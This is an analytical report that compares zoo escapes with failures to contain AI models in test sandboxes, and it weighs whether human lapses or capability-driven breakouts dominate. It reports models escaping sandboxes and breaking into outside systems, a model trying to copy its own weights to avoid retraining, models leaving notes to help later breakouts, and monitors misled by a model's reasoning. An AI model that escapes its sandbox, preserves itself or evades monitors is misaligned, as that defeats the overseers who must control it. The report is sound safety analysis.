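# Lapses and breakouts: what zoo escape records suggest about containing advanced AI

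## What containment is and how it can fail

Containment means keeping an animal, a person, an organism or an AI system within set limits. Zoos use walls and moats, and AI companies use software boundaries and network rules while they test their newest models. When something capable gets out, investigators first want to know whether it overcame the barrier or people left a way out. The remedy depends on the answer. A zoo needs a second lock or a better checklist if a keeper forgot a bolt, but it needs a different enclosure if a bear pulled steel mesh apart. Zoo records contain many cases of forgotten bolts, and some people infer from them that the controls around advanced AI will also fail mostly through human error.

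In this report, the *barrier* is whatever holds something in, such as a wall, a moat, a fence, a software boundary or a network rule. The *occupant* is what it holds in, such as a gorilla or a language model. An occupant can end up outside the barrier for four reasons.

### Four causes of failure

A *lapse* occurs when the people in charge leave an otherwise sound barrier open, unlocked, unrepaired or wrongly set up. In 2016, the gorilla Kumbuka got out of his den at London Zoo because a keeper had not properly secured one door and had not yet locked a second, according to *Kumbuka the Gorilla*, an account by the Zoological Society of London, which runs the zoo. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a computing equivalent. The AI company and its contractor believed certain test machines were offline, but the machines had live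 internet access.

A *mismeasured barrier* is closed and works as built, but it was never enough to hold its occupant or no longer is. In 2007, a tiger at San Francisco Zoo got over a wall 12 feet 5 inches high and killed a visitor. CBS News' *Escaped Tiger's Wall Was Lower Than Norm* reported that the national accrediting association recommended at least 16.4 feet. A milder computing case comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. Its staff blocked an AI agent (a model that acts through software tools) from nearly all outside networks, but the agent still identified who was running it from names left in the network settings.

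In a *breakout*, the occupant gets past a barrier that people had closed, maintained and reasonably thought adequate. An Andean bear named Ben worked at the steel mesh of his habitat until a cable gave way (Saint Louis Zoo, *Andean bear out of habitat again and returned safely*, 2023). OpenAI (2026) reported that its models had escaped an isolated test environment by finding and exploiting a previously unknown software flaw.

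In an *outside release*, a third party opens the barrier or takes the occupant out. One example is a thief who cuts the wire of an aviary and carries off a parrot. Another is a hacker who logs in with a stolen password and copies a model's weights, the file of numbers that training produces and that defines the model.

Lapses and mismeasured barriers both result from something that people did or failed to check, and the term *procedural failure* covers both. Mismeasured barriers are harder to distinguish from breakouts, because every breakout shows in hindsight that the barrier was too weak. The distinction depends on what people could reasonably have known beforehand. In San Francisco, measuring the wall would have shown its true height, which the zoo's director had given as 18 feet only a day before correcting the figure. In the zoo's partial defence, the director said that the association's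 inspectors had visited three years earlier and had not noted the wall as a deficiency. The bear's habitat had met the association's and the government's standards before it opened, and it had held several other bears, according to Saint Louis Zoo's *Andean Bear Ben to Move to New Home* (2023). That makes his first escape a fair example of a breakout. Sixteen days later he escaped again, through mesh that the zoo had reinforced with steel clips. By then the staff knew what this bear could do to mesh, so a strict reading might class the second escape as mismeasurement.

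One event can also have several causes. A gorilla named Evelyn escaped at least four times from a Los Angeles Zoo enclosure designed for bears, once by jumping off another gorilla's back, according to Security Management's *Sneaky Sea Lions and Humbolt Penguin Houdinis*. It takes both the unsuitable enclosure and her resourcefulness to explain how she got over the wall, so a record that allows only one cause would leave out half the explanation.

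Persuasion is hard to place among the four causes. An older proposal, known as AI boxing, would isolate a powerful AI from the world except for limited communication with a human liaison. LessWrong, an online forum with a long history of discussing the idea, lists two difficulties: the AI might find some other way to act on the world, or it might talk the liaison into letting it out. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Justin Corwin tested the second in role-play, each playing the AI against another person playing the guard. Yudkowsky played 5 games and Corwin played 26, and they talked their way out in many but not all of them. The games provide little evidence about real systems, because people played both parts and the text of Yudkowsky's games is not public. But they do show a gap in the definitions. A guard who opens the door against the rules has lapsed, but if the guard was part of the barrier and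 the occupant persuaded them to open it, the event is at least partly a breakout.

### How a sandbox holds an AI model

A *sandbox* is a closed computing environment in which a program runs without reaching other systems. The idea is older than today's AI. NIST's *Sandbox*, a glossary page of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, gives a definition from 2000 that covers untrusted applications in general. A sandboxed application usually cannot access the computer's files or network. The page's example is the Java applet, a small program that once ran inside web pages.

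*The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, from the UK AI Security Institute, describes a design in which the sandbox contains an AI agent's actions while the model itself runs outside it. When the model issues a command to run code, the testing software passes the command into the sandbox and the code runs there. A tiger that clears the wall has left its enclosure, but a model whose commands reach the internet is still on the same servers, and its operators can end the run. For a model to get out as a tiger does, someone or something would have to copy its weights elsewhere. Anthropic found no attempt by its models to do this in the incidents it reported.

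The institute grades isolation along three axes. *Tooling* isolation limits which tools the model may use and whether it may run code. *Host* isolation stops code inside the sandbox from taking over the computer it runs on. Operators can use lighter containers, which share the core of that computer's operating system, or virtual machines, which imitate a separate computer. The institute recommends virtual machines for high-risk tests. *Network* isolation controls what the sandbox can connect to, including the internet.

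Operators could cut the internet connection, but many tests would then stop working, because software tasks often require the model to download packages of ready-made code. A common compromise is a proxy, an intermediary that downloads packages, stores copies and supplies them on request. The model can connect only to the proxy. But because the proxy connects to both the model and the outside network, a flaw in it can open a route that the network rules were meant to close. OpenAI used a proxy, and the flaw that its models exploited was in it. Some testers instead connect a model to the live internet on purpose. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a test by the UK AI Security Institute in which a model with that permission took unauthorised actions online. No network barrier failed in that test, because the testers had chosen not to use one.

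Developers often switch off some of a model's safeguards for cybersecurity evaluations, which are meant to find the most that the underlying model can do. In a typical exercise, called capture the flag, the model has to break into a fictional organisation's machines and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Publicly released models come with classifiers, separate programs that watch for dangerous activity and block it. Classifiers would interrupt the behaviour that testers want to measure, and testers could then learn nothing about the model from a low score. Developers differ in which safeguards they remove. OpenAI removed the classifiers and also used versions of its models that were less inclined to refuse hacking tasks. Anthropic removed classifiers and monitoring but kept the models' safety training, and in a later assessment it described running without cyber safeguards as standard for evaluations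 of this kind.

The practice is defensible, but without the classifiers, containment depends more on the sandbox, which has to hold a model instructed to attack things. Anthropic concedes in its post that the method is "safe only if the evaluation is appropriately contained", and adds that the safeguards on its public models would have blocked what happened.

### Misconfigurations, zero-days and credentials

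Two kinds of weakness cause many failures of software barriers. A *misconfiguration* is a setting that makes a system behave differently from how its operators intend or believe, even though the software is following its settings. NIST's *misconfiguration* entry describes an incorrect or suboptimal configuration that may lead to vulnerabilities. A *zero-day* is a flaw in the software itself that its maker does not know about when someone first exploits it. NIST's *zero day attack* entry also covers hardware.

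In practice, lapses and breakouts differ in what a careful operator could have done. Trying to open a web page from a test machine will show whether the internet is on, and Anthropic lists checks of that sort among the measures that could have prevented its incidents. No checklist can find a flaw that nobody knows about, although a second barrier may limit the damage. So an escape through a misconfiguration is usually a lapse, and one through a zero-day is usually a breakout. But if the maker has published a fix and the operator fails to install it, the next escape through the same flaw is a lapse. Published figures can obscure the distinction, since NIST generally counts both software flaws and configuration errors as "vulnerabilities".

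A *credential* is a password, key or token that proves the right to use a system. NIST's *credential* entry defines it more broadly as evidence of a person's right to credit or authority. Credentials make it harder to sort cases by cause, because a system that accepts a stolen password is working as designed. The cause depends on how the password was obtained. If an employee pasted it into a public web page and a model found it there, the cause is a human lapse. If an intruder stole it and used it to take the model, the case is an outside release, though a lapse may have made the theft possible.

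### Keeping a model in and keeping people out

In a zoo, the same barrier keeps animals in and visitors out. Under the American accreditation standard quoted by CBS News, barriers should keep "the animals and people apart from each other". Computing uses separate measures for these two jobs. Sandboxing confines a model's actions, and *access control* keeps out unauthorised people and programs. NIST defines access control as granting or denying specific requests to use information or to enter a physical facility. For an advanced AI model, it determines who may send the model questions, copy its weights or enter the server room.

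Sandboxes and access control also face different adversaries. A sandbox has to withstand the model, while access control has to withstand criminals, foreign intelligence services and employees, some of whom have valid credentials. A company could run a flawless sandbox and still lose its model to a contractor with a copied key, so a good record at one is poor evidence about the other. However, a model that gets out of its sandbox will run into other organisations' access controls. In the incidents of 2026, weak passwords and exposed credentials helped models get past those controls.

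### Base rates and reference classes

An argument from zoos to AI relies on a *base rate*, which is how often something happens in a group of comparable cases, called the *reference class*. Suppose a register lists 100 escapes, of which 90 were procedural failures and 10 were breakouts. The base rate of breakouts is 10%. If 20 of the escapes were by great apes, and 8 of those were breakouts, the rate is 40% among apes and 2.5% among the other 80 escapes. All three figures are correct. Someone predicting whether the next escape by an unfamiliar, clever animal will be a breakout has to choose one of them, and the register doesn't show which one applies.

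Real counts have the same problem. BBC Science Focus' *The greatest zoo escapes in history* cites a *Washington Post* analysis of news reports that found 134 zoo escapes over 130 years, 17 of them by monkeys and apes. The article infers from this that primates are the most likely animals to escape. The count cannot establish that without the number of primates in zoos, because a common animal will escape often even if each individual rarely escapes. The analysis also includes only animals that left the grounds, so it would omit Kumbuka, Ben and the San Francisco tiger, even though the tiger killed someone.

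The choice of question matters as much as the choice of reference class. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which its models could have obtained internet access, and found six that led to intrusions into real organisations, or about one in 23,500. That rate is reassuring about the average run, but it doesn't show what share of failures are lapses. In this small set, all of them were, since the same misconfiguration lay behind every case. An AI model under test also belongs to several reference classes. It is an occupant under human care, like a zoo animal, but it is also an attacker looking for flaws in software, so records of hacking may suit it better than records of zoo escapes.

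### Three views of the inference

There are three views on how far the pattern in zoo escapes applies to AI. The first is that most containment failures are lapses, and that AI failures will be too, because people run the barriers in both cases and make the same sorts of mistakes. The second is that breakouts become the main cause as capability grows, so a record of weaker occupants is a misleading guide to stronger ones. The third is that the two causes can't be separated so neatly, because capable occupants will escape mainly by finding and exploiting people's small errors. These views differ on whether zoo animals are a fair reference class for AI, whether the share of breakouts rises with the occupant's ability, and whether most escapes have a single cause. They also differ on whether the most common kind of failure is the most harmful, and so on where a security team should spend its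 next hour.

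## The view that most containment failures are lapses

People who expect most containment failures to be lapses argue that even careful keepers have many more chances to make a mistake than the people who build the enclosure. A zoo builds a wall once, and if the wall is high enough and doesn't decay, nobody has to get it right again. Keepers open the door in that wall every day to feed the animal or clean its den, and each time somebody has to remember to lock it.

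### Counting the openings

Suppose keepers open a door 20 times a day, or 7,300 times a year, and leave it unlocked once in every 10,000 openings. They would average 0.73 lapses a year. The chance of a year with no lapses would be 0.9999 to the power of 7,300, or about 48%, so the chance of at least one would be about 52%.

Now suppose the designers of the wall were a hundred times less reliable than the keepers, with a 1 in 100 chance of misjudging it. They made that judgement only once, so the risk of a bad wall stays at 1% for as long as the enclosure stands. The risk from the door reaches 1% after five days.

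If a second keeper tries the door after every opening and independently catches nine lapses in ten, the expected number falls to 0.073 a year and the chance of at least one falls to about 7%. Another check of the same quality would bring that chance below 1%.

The error rate of 1 in 10,000 is an assumption, and it may be too low. Human reliability engineers estimate how often people make mistakes in tasks such as operating a nuclear plant. Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, use a standard value of 1 in 1,000 for a simple action. At that rate the door would be left unlocked about seven times a year, and the second keeper would only bring the chance of at least one lapse back down to 52%. A keeper who knows there is a tiger behind the door may well do better than an operator at a control panel. Still, a tenfold increase in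 the assumed error rate raises the chance of a lapse from about half to near certainty, so the calculation is more useful for showing why doors matter than for predicting how often they fail.

This view also counts unlocked doors as failures. They are more common than escapes, because an animal gets out only if it finds the door before a keeper does. The view also assumes that a wall stays as secure as it was on the day the zoo finished it. That is reasonable for an animal that ignores the wall, but less so for one that tries to get past it every day.

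### Test environments as doors

AI developers keep rebuilding their barriers. They set up a new environment for a new kind of test, install software in it, adjust the network rules, connect a newer model and sometimes hand the whole setup to a contractor. Each change is like opening an enclosure door, because someone could leave a route open without noticing.

By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing training environments, the simulated tasks in which a model practises and earns rewards, faster than its systems could vet them. In April it froze changes to them for about a month and, during that time, flagged more than 10% of the environments in use. That figure overstates the rate of containment faults, because it also includes broken tasks and rewards that a model could earn by cheating. After the summer's incidents, Anthropic ran automated monitors over transcripts of recent internal evaluations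 to find misconfigured sandboxes and models that had broken out of correctly configured ones. It found various misconfigurations that models had made use of, none of which led to a compromise outside the sandbox. It found no breakouts among the evaluations run inside its own sandbox tooling. This second result bears more directly on whether most failures are lapses, and it matches what the view predicts, but it comes from one company's automated search of its own records.

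Handovers between organisations create more opportunities for lapses. Anthropic's July incidents arose from a misunderstanding with its contractor, Irregular, about internet access. Irregular then reported a similar fault in its tests of OpenAI's models. In response, OpenAI (2026) listed matters to review in its work with outside testers, including test scope, requests for internet access, credential handling and stopping conditions. Both organisations need the same understanding of the test machines on each of these points.

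Irregular also ran the environment in which a Meta model reached an outside company. But Robinson (2026) warns against treating the whole summer as one failure, since Irregular had no part in the OpenAI models' break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A shared contractor makes failures harder to count. The zoo calculation treats each door opening as a new chance to err, but a wrong software setting stays wrong on every run until somebody notices it, so one mistake can affect thousands of runs. Irregular argued that its cases were "not materially separate incidents" because they came from a single test scenario. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, disagreed in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*: "A shared root cause is not the same thing as a single incident." With so few cases, the share of AI failures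 that are lapses could depend on whether Irregular's mistake is counted once or once for each victim.

Containment can fail because conditions change after testers set it up. In one of Irregular's tests, the fictional target had the same name as a real website. Irregular blamed human oversight, but it also noted that somebody can register a matching domain after the testers have designed the exercise. Woodward pointed out that repeated rechecking would fix only the problem of later registration. Conditions can also change during a single run. Daniel Alabi, an engineer at the University of Illinois, argues in *When the sandbox won't hold* (Ramesh, 2026) that a long task can create new risks as it proceeds, and that each change should prompt a fresh assessment of whether to continue.

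### Who holds the view

Many security practitioners read the incidents of 2026 as lapses. In Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* (2026), Aviv Nahum, who runs Above Security, called them "preventable security mistakes" and not "autonomous rebellion". Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) quoted Irregular as saying that its case "wasn't a 'sandbox escape or a sophisticated cyber action'". In the same article, Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy described keeping test models off the internet as a matter of "basic control measures".

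Others were surprised only by the AI companies' surprise. Axios' *AI agents have a history of escaping tests* reports a 2019 case described by Snehal Antani, head of the security company Horizon3.ai. A prototype agent running on a co-founder's home network found the administration page of a sound card, looked up its default password and logged in. A misconfigured firewall then let the agent out to scan other systems. Antani's case consists almost entirely of lapses. Evan Peña of the startup Armadin told Axios about a case that fits this view less well, in which an agent tried to break out of the virtual machine hosting its exercise because it reasoned that the answer might be on the system behind it.

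The newsletter writer daveshap states the view most fully in *AI Escapes Containment (But it doesn't matter)*, summing up the lesson as "Mostly Boring Security". In several of the incidents, daveshap argues, the model found that the security design wasn't enforcing what its operators believed it was, and it defeated nothing sophisticated. The controls that mattered before AI, such as narrow permissions and limits on outgoing connections, still matter. But weak security fails sooner against an AI agent, because the agent looks for another route when one is blocked, while an ordinary malicious script generally follows fixed steps.

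In July, Anthropic took a similar position on its own case, judging the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (the harness is the software that runs a test). It later concluded that its models' reasoning had been biased and their conduct reckless, but it still believes that proper isolation from the internet would have prevented the incidents. These views are compatible because a lapse can explain how a model got out without excusing what the model did next.

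The Hugging Face break-in is the hard case for this view, because OpenAI's models got out through a zero-day. daveshap concedes that it showed real offensive ability, but Jake Williams of IANS Research concedes much less. In *The OpenAI/Hugging Face rogue AI agent attack*, solomonh quotes his response to talk of an escaped model: "you failed to build the sandbox correctly, so of course it escaped". If that reasoning applied to every escape, no event could count as a breakout, and the view would be true by definition.

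A more specific criticism concerns the design of OpenAI's sandbox. Three weeks before OpenAI disclosed the break-in, one of its engineers gave a public talk on how the company isolates agents in small virtual machines. The Stack reported that the models left by another route, a package proxy that OpenAI had deliberately let them reach. Jason Keirstead of the company LangGuard AI told The Stack that the connection was unnecessary, because someone outside the sandbox could have fetched the software and put it where the agents could only read it. In a blog post about the escapes, Alderson wrote that every security specialist Alderson knew would have rejected the design in review.

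These critics spoke after the event, when the weak point was public. If they are right that a competent reviewer would have objected beforehand, OpenAI mismeasured its barrier, and the escape was a procedural failure. It still wouldn't be a lapse, because nobody forgot to turn on a safeguard, and a routine check would have found every control set as the designers intended. The claim that people were at fault therefore covers more of the 2026 incidents than the claim that people left a safeguard off, and practitioners tend to conflate the two.

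Some of them also have a commercial interest in this view. Nahum, Antani and Keirstead all work for security companies, which benefit if customers believe that failures can be prevented. Anthropic had an interest in it too, since a company can correct a network setting more easily than a model's character. Irregular's admission is harder to dismiss on these grounds, because it reflects badly on the secure testing that Irregular sells.

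If most containment failures are lapses, it makes sense to improve ordinary security before inventing new methods. Robert Costello of Merlin Group told Axios that leading AI companies should be designing systems "that assume human error". Peña and Antani would treat an agent like a potentially disloyal employee, with limited permissions and a log of everything it does. Anthropic now asks its outside testers to verify the sandbox before every evaluation. Matt Fredrikson, who runs the testing firm Gray Swan, is less sure that ordinary security will be enough, and told Semafor that "you probably need new best practices". According to CyberScoop's *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents*, Irregular, which reviewed the incidents, thinks that better use of existing safeguards could prevent most incidents of this kind, but that this may stop being true as models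 grow stronger.

### When checks fail together

All this advice relies on checks, and the 7% in the zoo example holds only if the second keeper's errors are independent of the first's. If whatever misled the first keeper also misleads the second, the check will catch fewer errors than that figure implies.

Nuclear engineers have a standard way to allow for this. It comes from a 1983 handbook for a method called THERP, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction. Let *k* be the chance that a check fails when it is independent of the original error, and let *a* be the degree of dependence, from 0 to 1. Once the first person has erred, the chance that the check also fails is

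*a* + (1 − *a*) × *k*

The handbook gives five levels of dependence. For a check that misses one lapse in ten on its own, these levels change the zoo example as follows.

| Dependence | *a* | Lapses the check misses | Undetected lapses a year | Chance of at least one a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 10% | 0.07 | 7% |
| Low | 1/20 | 14.5% | 0.11 | 10% |
| Moderate | 1/7 | 23% | 0.17 | 15% |
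| High | 1/2 | 55% | 0.40 | 33% |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 0.73 | 52% |

The levels are guesses. Yang and Park point out that the handbook assigned them without a documented technical basis and recommended revising them when data became available, yet analysts have used them unchanged for over four decades. They have begun to estimate *a* from experiments in which students operated a simulated reactor. In one pair of steps, two of 15 students got the first step wrong and both also got the second wrong, which gives complete dependence. In another pair, five got the first step wrong and only one of them also got the second wrong, which gives about 20%. The estimates for the eight pairs they list range from 20% to 100%, and half are above 50%. These counts are too small to be strong evidence, and every pair listed includes at least one double failure, which pushes the estimates up. The same student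 also performed both steps, so the estimates are better evidence about a keeper who rechecks their own work than about a colleague who checks it.

The reason for the first person's error matters more than the number of people checking. *Guidance on Dependence Assessment in SPAR-H* (Whaley and Kelly, 2012), a paper on a related method, distinguishes slips from mistakes. Someone who understands the situation but forgets a step is no more likely to err at the next one, while someone who has misunderstood the situation will probably keep making errors that fit the misunderstanding. A different crew doesn't guarantee independence either, because a whole organisation can share a wrong belief.

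A keeper who forgets a bolt has slipped, and a colleague who tries the door will probably notice. The failure at Irregular, by contrast, was a mistake in Whaley and Kelly's sense. A reviewer who asked either company whether the machines were offline, or read the test instructions, would have received the same wrong answer. The later safeguards had similar trouble. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after a run, and found that they would have missed the most worrying of its incidents because the model's reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. Anthropic's first search for incidents covered the runs in which it believed internet access had been possible, and missed others that also had access.

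Even a working alarm can fail to correct a wrong belief. Alderson points to a warning at OpenAI on June 27, two weeks before the Hugging Face breach. A monitoring tool flagged unusual network activity, and responders correctly traced it to a cybersecurity evaluation but advised that the run did not need to be stopped. They may have found the activity less alarming because the evaluation was meant to test hacking. Whaley and Kelly warn that information does not break the dependence between one error and the next if people explain it away.

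Adding more reviewers is a poor remedy. When colleagues look over an operator's shoulder, the method that Whaley and Kelly discuss treats the second checker as at least moderately dependent and the third as at least highly dependent. Under this rule, three checks on the zoo door, the first of them fully independent, would leave a 0.9% chance of an undetected lapse each year, compared with less than 0.1% if all three were independent.

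Fresh information works better. Whaley and Kelly give the example of reactor operators who disbelieve their instruments as the coolant level drops. If the level falls far enough, the pumps begin to labour and set off alarms. Whaley and Kelly judge this enough to make the operators think again, so they treat the operators' next action as independent of the first error. Trying to open a web page from inside a sandbox also provides fresh information, because the result doesn't depend on what anyone believes about the settings.

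Dependence between checks weakens the practitioners' advice more than their diagnosis. If checks overlap, more lapses get through than multiplying their failure rates would predict, so lapses make up a larger share of all failures. But a company that responds to each incident by adding another signature from someone reading the same document will get much less protection than it expects.

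## The view that breakouts take over as capability grows

People who expect breakouts to become the main problem can accept that most recorded escapes so far were lapses, but they dispute whether that proportion carries over to AI. Zoo animals are far less capable than their keepers, and zoos build each enclosure to hold the species inside it. If an enclosure works, an animal can get out almost only when somebody makes a mistake, such as leaving a door unlocked. A high share of lapses may therefore show only that the enclosures were well built.

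### What a share of lapses measures

Suppose two zoos have equally careless keepers, whose mistakes let an animal out once every two years on average. At the first zoo the walls are high, and an animal gets over one only once in 50 years, so lapses cause 96% of escapes. At the second zoo the walls are lower, and an animal gets over one every two years on average, so lapses cause half. The difference comes entirely from the walls, but someone who studied only the first zoo could easily conclude that human error causes nearly all escapes at any zoo.

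Zoos can build such walls because animals' abilities change very little. A tiger born this year will jump about as high as its grandparents did, so a wall that has held tigers for decades will probably hold this one. AI developers have no such history to rely on, because each generation of models can do things that the last could not. They also run many tests to find out what a new model can do, so they must choose a barrier before they know how strong it needs to be. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the July break-in mainly to a research model used only inside the company. OpenAI therefore could not draw on anyone else's experience of containing that model.

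### A model with two rates

Let *L* be the number of failures a year from lapses and *B* the number from breakouts. Then

total failures = *L* + *B*

and breakouts make up *B* / (*L* + *B*) of the total. *B* rises with the occupant's capability. In the simplest version, *L* stays where it is.

At the first zoo's rates of *L* = 0.5 and *B* = 0.02 a year, breakouts are about 4% of failures. If *B* doubles every six months (an assumption for illustration only), it will equal *L* after log₂(0.5 / 0.02), or about 4.6, doublings, which takes roughly 2.3 years.

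Now suppose that better procedures first cut *L* to 0.05. Total failures fall from 0.52 to 0.07 a year, but the share that are breakouts immediately rises from 4% to 29%, even though neither the occupants nor the barriers have changed. *B* now overtakes *L* in about eight months.

So the share of failures that are lapses varies, and good procedure lowers it. A rising share of breakouts can be a sign of careful management, but it also means that managers have less to gain from further care of the same kind. Over the first two years, the better procedures cut the expected number of failures by roughly three quarters, from about 1.2 to 0.3. Over four years they cut it by only about a third, from 5.7 to 3.9, because by then most failures are breakouts.

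Nobody has measured how fast *B* grows for AI, but some groups have estimated how fast models are improving at hacking. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* measures the length of the security tasks that models can complete, based on how long a human expert would need. In November 2025 the institute estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had revised the estimate to 4.7 months, and two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, exceeded both trends. Lyptus Research, a safety research firm that used ten security professionals for comparison, found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months safety researchers find*. If *B* grew at these rates, the crossover would come at the following times.

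| Doubling time of *B* | Overtakes *L* = 0.5 | Overtakes *L* = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 4.7 months | 1.8 years | 6 months |
| 5.7 months | 2.2 years | 8 months |
| 6 months (illustration) | 2.3 years | 8 months |
| 8 months | 3.1 years | 11 months |

The projection depends heavily on whether a model that can complete tasks twice as long also breaks out twice as often, and it may not. The institute's tasks are self-contained exercises, and the institute cautions that its results don't show how well these abilities would work against defended real-world systems. The starting rates are also invented, though errors in them affect the result less than one might expect. If *B* began at 0.002, a tenth of the assumed figure, the first crossover would move from 2.3 years to about 4.

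The model also leaves out mismeasured barriers, and this omission could hide the change it predicts. A barrier that was adequate for last year's AI system may be too weak for this year's. Once everyone knows that AI systems improve every few months, it is hard to argue that the developer had reasonable grounds to trust the old barrier, so the escape counts as a procedural failure. An analyst could therefore keep reporting that nearly all failures were procedural, even as AI systems got past more and more barriers that were closed and working as built.

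### One success, shared walls and deliberate search

A zoo that loses a bear usually gets it back and has only one animal to find, whereas software can run in more than one place at once. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* points out that a model able to escape its sandbox might eventually copy its weights elsewhere on the internet and run there. In a controlled test in 2025, Claude Opus 4 tried to steal and back up its own weights after testers led it to believe that a hostile actor would retrain it. If an escape of that kind can't be undone, defenders have to stop every attempt.

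Developers also give models many chances to break out, and small risks add up over test runs as they do each time a keeper opens a door. The runs may not be independent. Platformer reports that OpenAI's models had written notes to help with later breakouts, so a discovery in one run could make the next breakout easier, whereas a bear that learns to work a cable loose can't teach bears at other zoos.

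Barriers may also fail together. A tiger that could clear 17 feet could escape over a wall of the recommended 16.4 feet, and over every other wall of that height. Its first escape would be a poor basis for estimating how many more would follow. Software barriers are even more alike, since many organisations build them from the same few programs.

The best evidence for such a threshold comes from Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape*. They built 18 test sandboxes, each with a deliberately planted weakness, and enclosed each one in a second sandbox for safety. They told the models to escape but not what the weakness was. On the two easiest of five difficulty levels, which included common configuration mistakes, the larger models usually escaped. The best models succeeded in 40% of attempts at the third level, and none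 succeeded at the fourth or fifth. Within two months of publication, the researchers had tested newer models, and Claude Mythos Preview escaped from all 18 sandboxes at least once in five attempts. Its 14 failed runs all ended with the sandbox crashing.

The jump is partly an effect of the test's design. The newer models could use up to 100 million tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes) on each attempt, while the earlier ones could use only 2.5 million. Marchand and colleagues found that success generally rose with the number of tokens, and they warn that a lack of successes at a small budget doesn't show that a barrier is safe. The sandboxes also had deliberate flaws, and nobody was watching them. The results therefore show how quickly models learned to exploit known weaknesses, not that they can defeat a well-maintained barrier. But an operator who had relied on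 the difficulty of the top two levels would have had very little warning.

Zoo escape records also include no animal that could search for a way out as a language model can. A bear can pull at the mesh in front of it, but it can't read about how the mesh was made or try a thousand variations overnight. A language model has been trained on a lot of text about the software that confines it, and many of the attempts in Marchand and colleagues' original tests cost only about a dollar. The models in that study were told to escape, but some models search without being told to. *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, a July 2026 post on LessWrong, discusses a model that OpenAI had trained to keep working for long periods. When the limits of its sandbox got in the way of a task, the model looked for ways around them.

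### Doubts about confining AI, from 1993 to 2026

Scepticism about confinement is much older than the systems now under test. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) called confinement "intrinsically impractical". He was answering the engineer Eric Drexler, who had argued that rules or physical confinement would let people safely examine and use the work of superhuman machines. Vinge asked readers to imagine themselves locked in a house with only a limited data link to captors who thought a million times more slowly. The prisoner could plan for five years in less than three minutes of the captors' time. Vinge thought the prisoner would sooner or later offer helpful advice that also happened to set them free.

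Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues later argued, in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016), that strict containment is impossible in principle because of the limits of computation. Suppose a checker could always tell whether running a program would harm people. For any program, we could write a new one that first runs the original to the end and then does something harmful. The new program is harmful only if the original finishes, so the checker could also tell whether any program finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this in every case, so the checker can't exist.

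The proof is sound, but it has little bearing on sandboxes. *On Controllability of AI* (2020), which is pessimistic about containment, notes that the proof applies only to arbitrary programs. A checker could refuse to run any program it couldn't verify, and disconnecting a cable works without anyone having to predict what the program will do. The same paper cites a more practical objection from the philosopher David Chalmers, who called a system that lets no information out "impossible, or at least pointless". People build an AI to get something from it, so they have to leave some channel open.

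Others took these difficulties as a reason to build better sandboxes. In *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2017) gave advice on developing reliable sandboxes for "intelligent programs of all levels". They treated attacks from inside the sandbox and manipulation of the people around it as engineering problems.

After the Hugging Face break-in, the argument moved from imagined superintelligence to existing models. In *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026), Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing company Apollo Research, asks what to expect of much more powerful models if this one could not be contained. An unnamed OpenAI employee told Booth that models had broken out of sandboxes before and the company always tried to patch them, but that "it's impossible to patch every single thing that a creative AI can do". Peter Wildeford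 of the AI Policy Network supports stronger containment but wants people to prepare for a world in which "even best practices aren't really good enough".

In *More On An Internal OpenAI Model Hacking Into HuggingFace*, Zvi Mowshowitz goes further, arguing that no practical sandbox will hold a sufficiently advanced and motivated AI while still letting it do its work. He rejects the explanation that OpenAI simply misconfigured its sandbox, because the company had patched it repeatedly and the model had kept finding new ways out. This is a good reason to doubt that a single mistake explains everything, but it doesn't prove that every barrier was sound, since a badly designed sandbox would also need repeated patching.

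Ajeya Cotra of the research organisation METR, who helped investigate the break-in at OpenAI's offices, makes a more limited claim. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), she calls concentrating only on securing test environments a "losing battle", because agents will be much more capable in six months and will look hard for holes if they have the same motives. Her claim is about growth, so it doesn't depend on perfect containment being impossible. *B* depends on how hard the occupant tries as well as how able it is, and Cotra suggests a remedy that the model leaves out. She wants laboratories and governments to develop standards so that AI systems no longer have a motive to cheat.

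Several of these people work for organisations concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, and a break-in makes their work look more urgent, just as preventable mistakes bring business to security firms. But the quiet outcome of a first incident is weak evidence against their view. *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, a newsletter post, compares people who were reassured by that outcome to townspeople who see light rain from the outer edge of a hurricane and decide the storm is harmless.

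### Lapses can rise too, and barriers can improve

The model holds *L* fixed, which is hard to defend. Developers who race each other build more test environments and have less time to check each one. A person close to OpenAI told the Financial Times, as quoted by thezvi, that they blamed the break-in on a very fast race, underestimating the AI model and preparing too little for safety. Marchand and colleagues note that the easiest weaknesses in their study are typical of improvised test set-ups and fast-moving prototypes. A more capable AI will also find more of the gaps that people leave, so growing capability will raise *L* too.

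If *L* doubled every year while *B* doubled every six months, the crossover would come after 4.6 years instead of 2.3. If both doubled every six months, it would never come, and breakouts would stay at 4% of failures. The people who expect lapses to dominate would then be right, but laboratories would still become less safe, because total failures would rise from one every two years to about 13 a year in 2.3 years.

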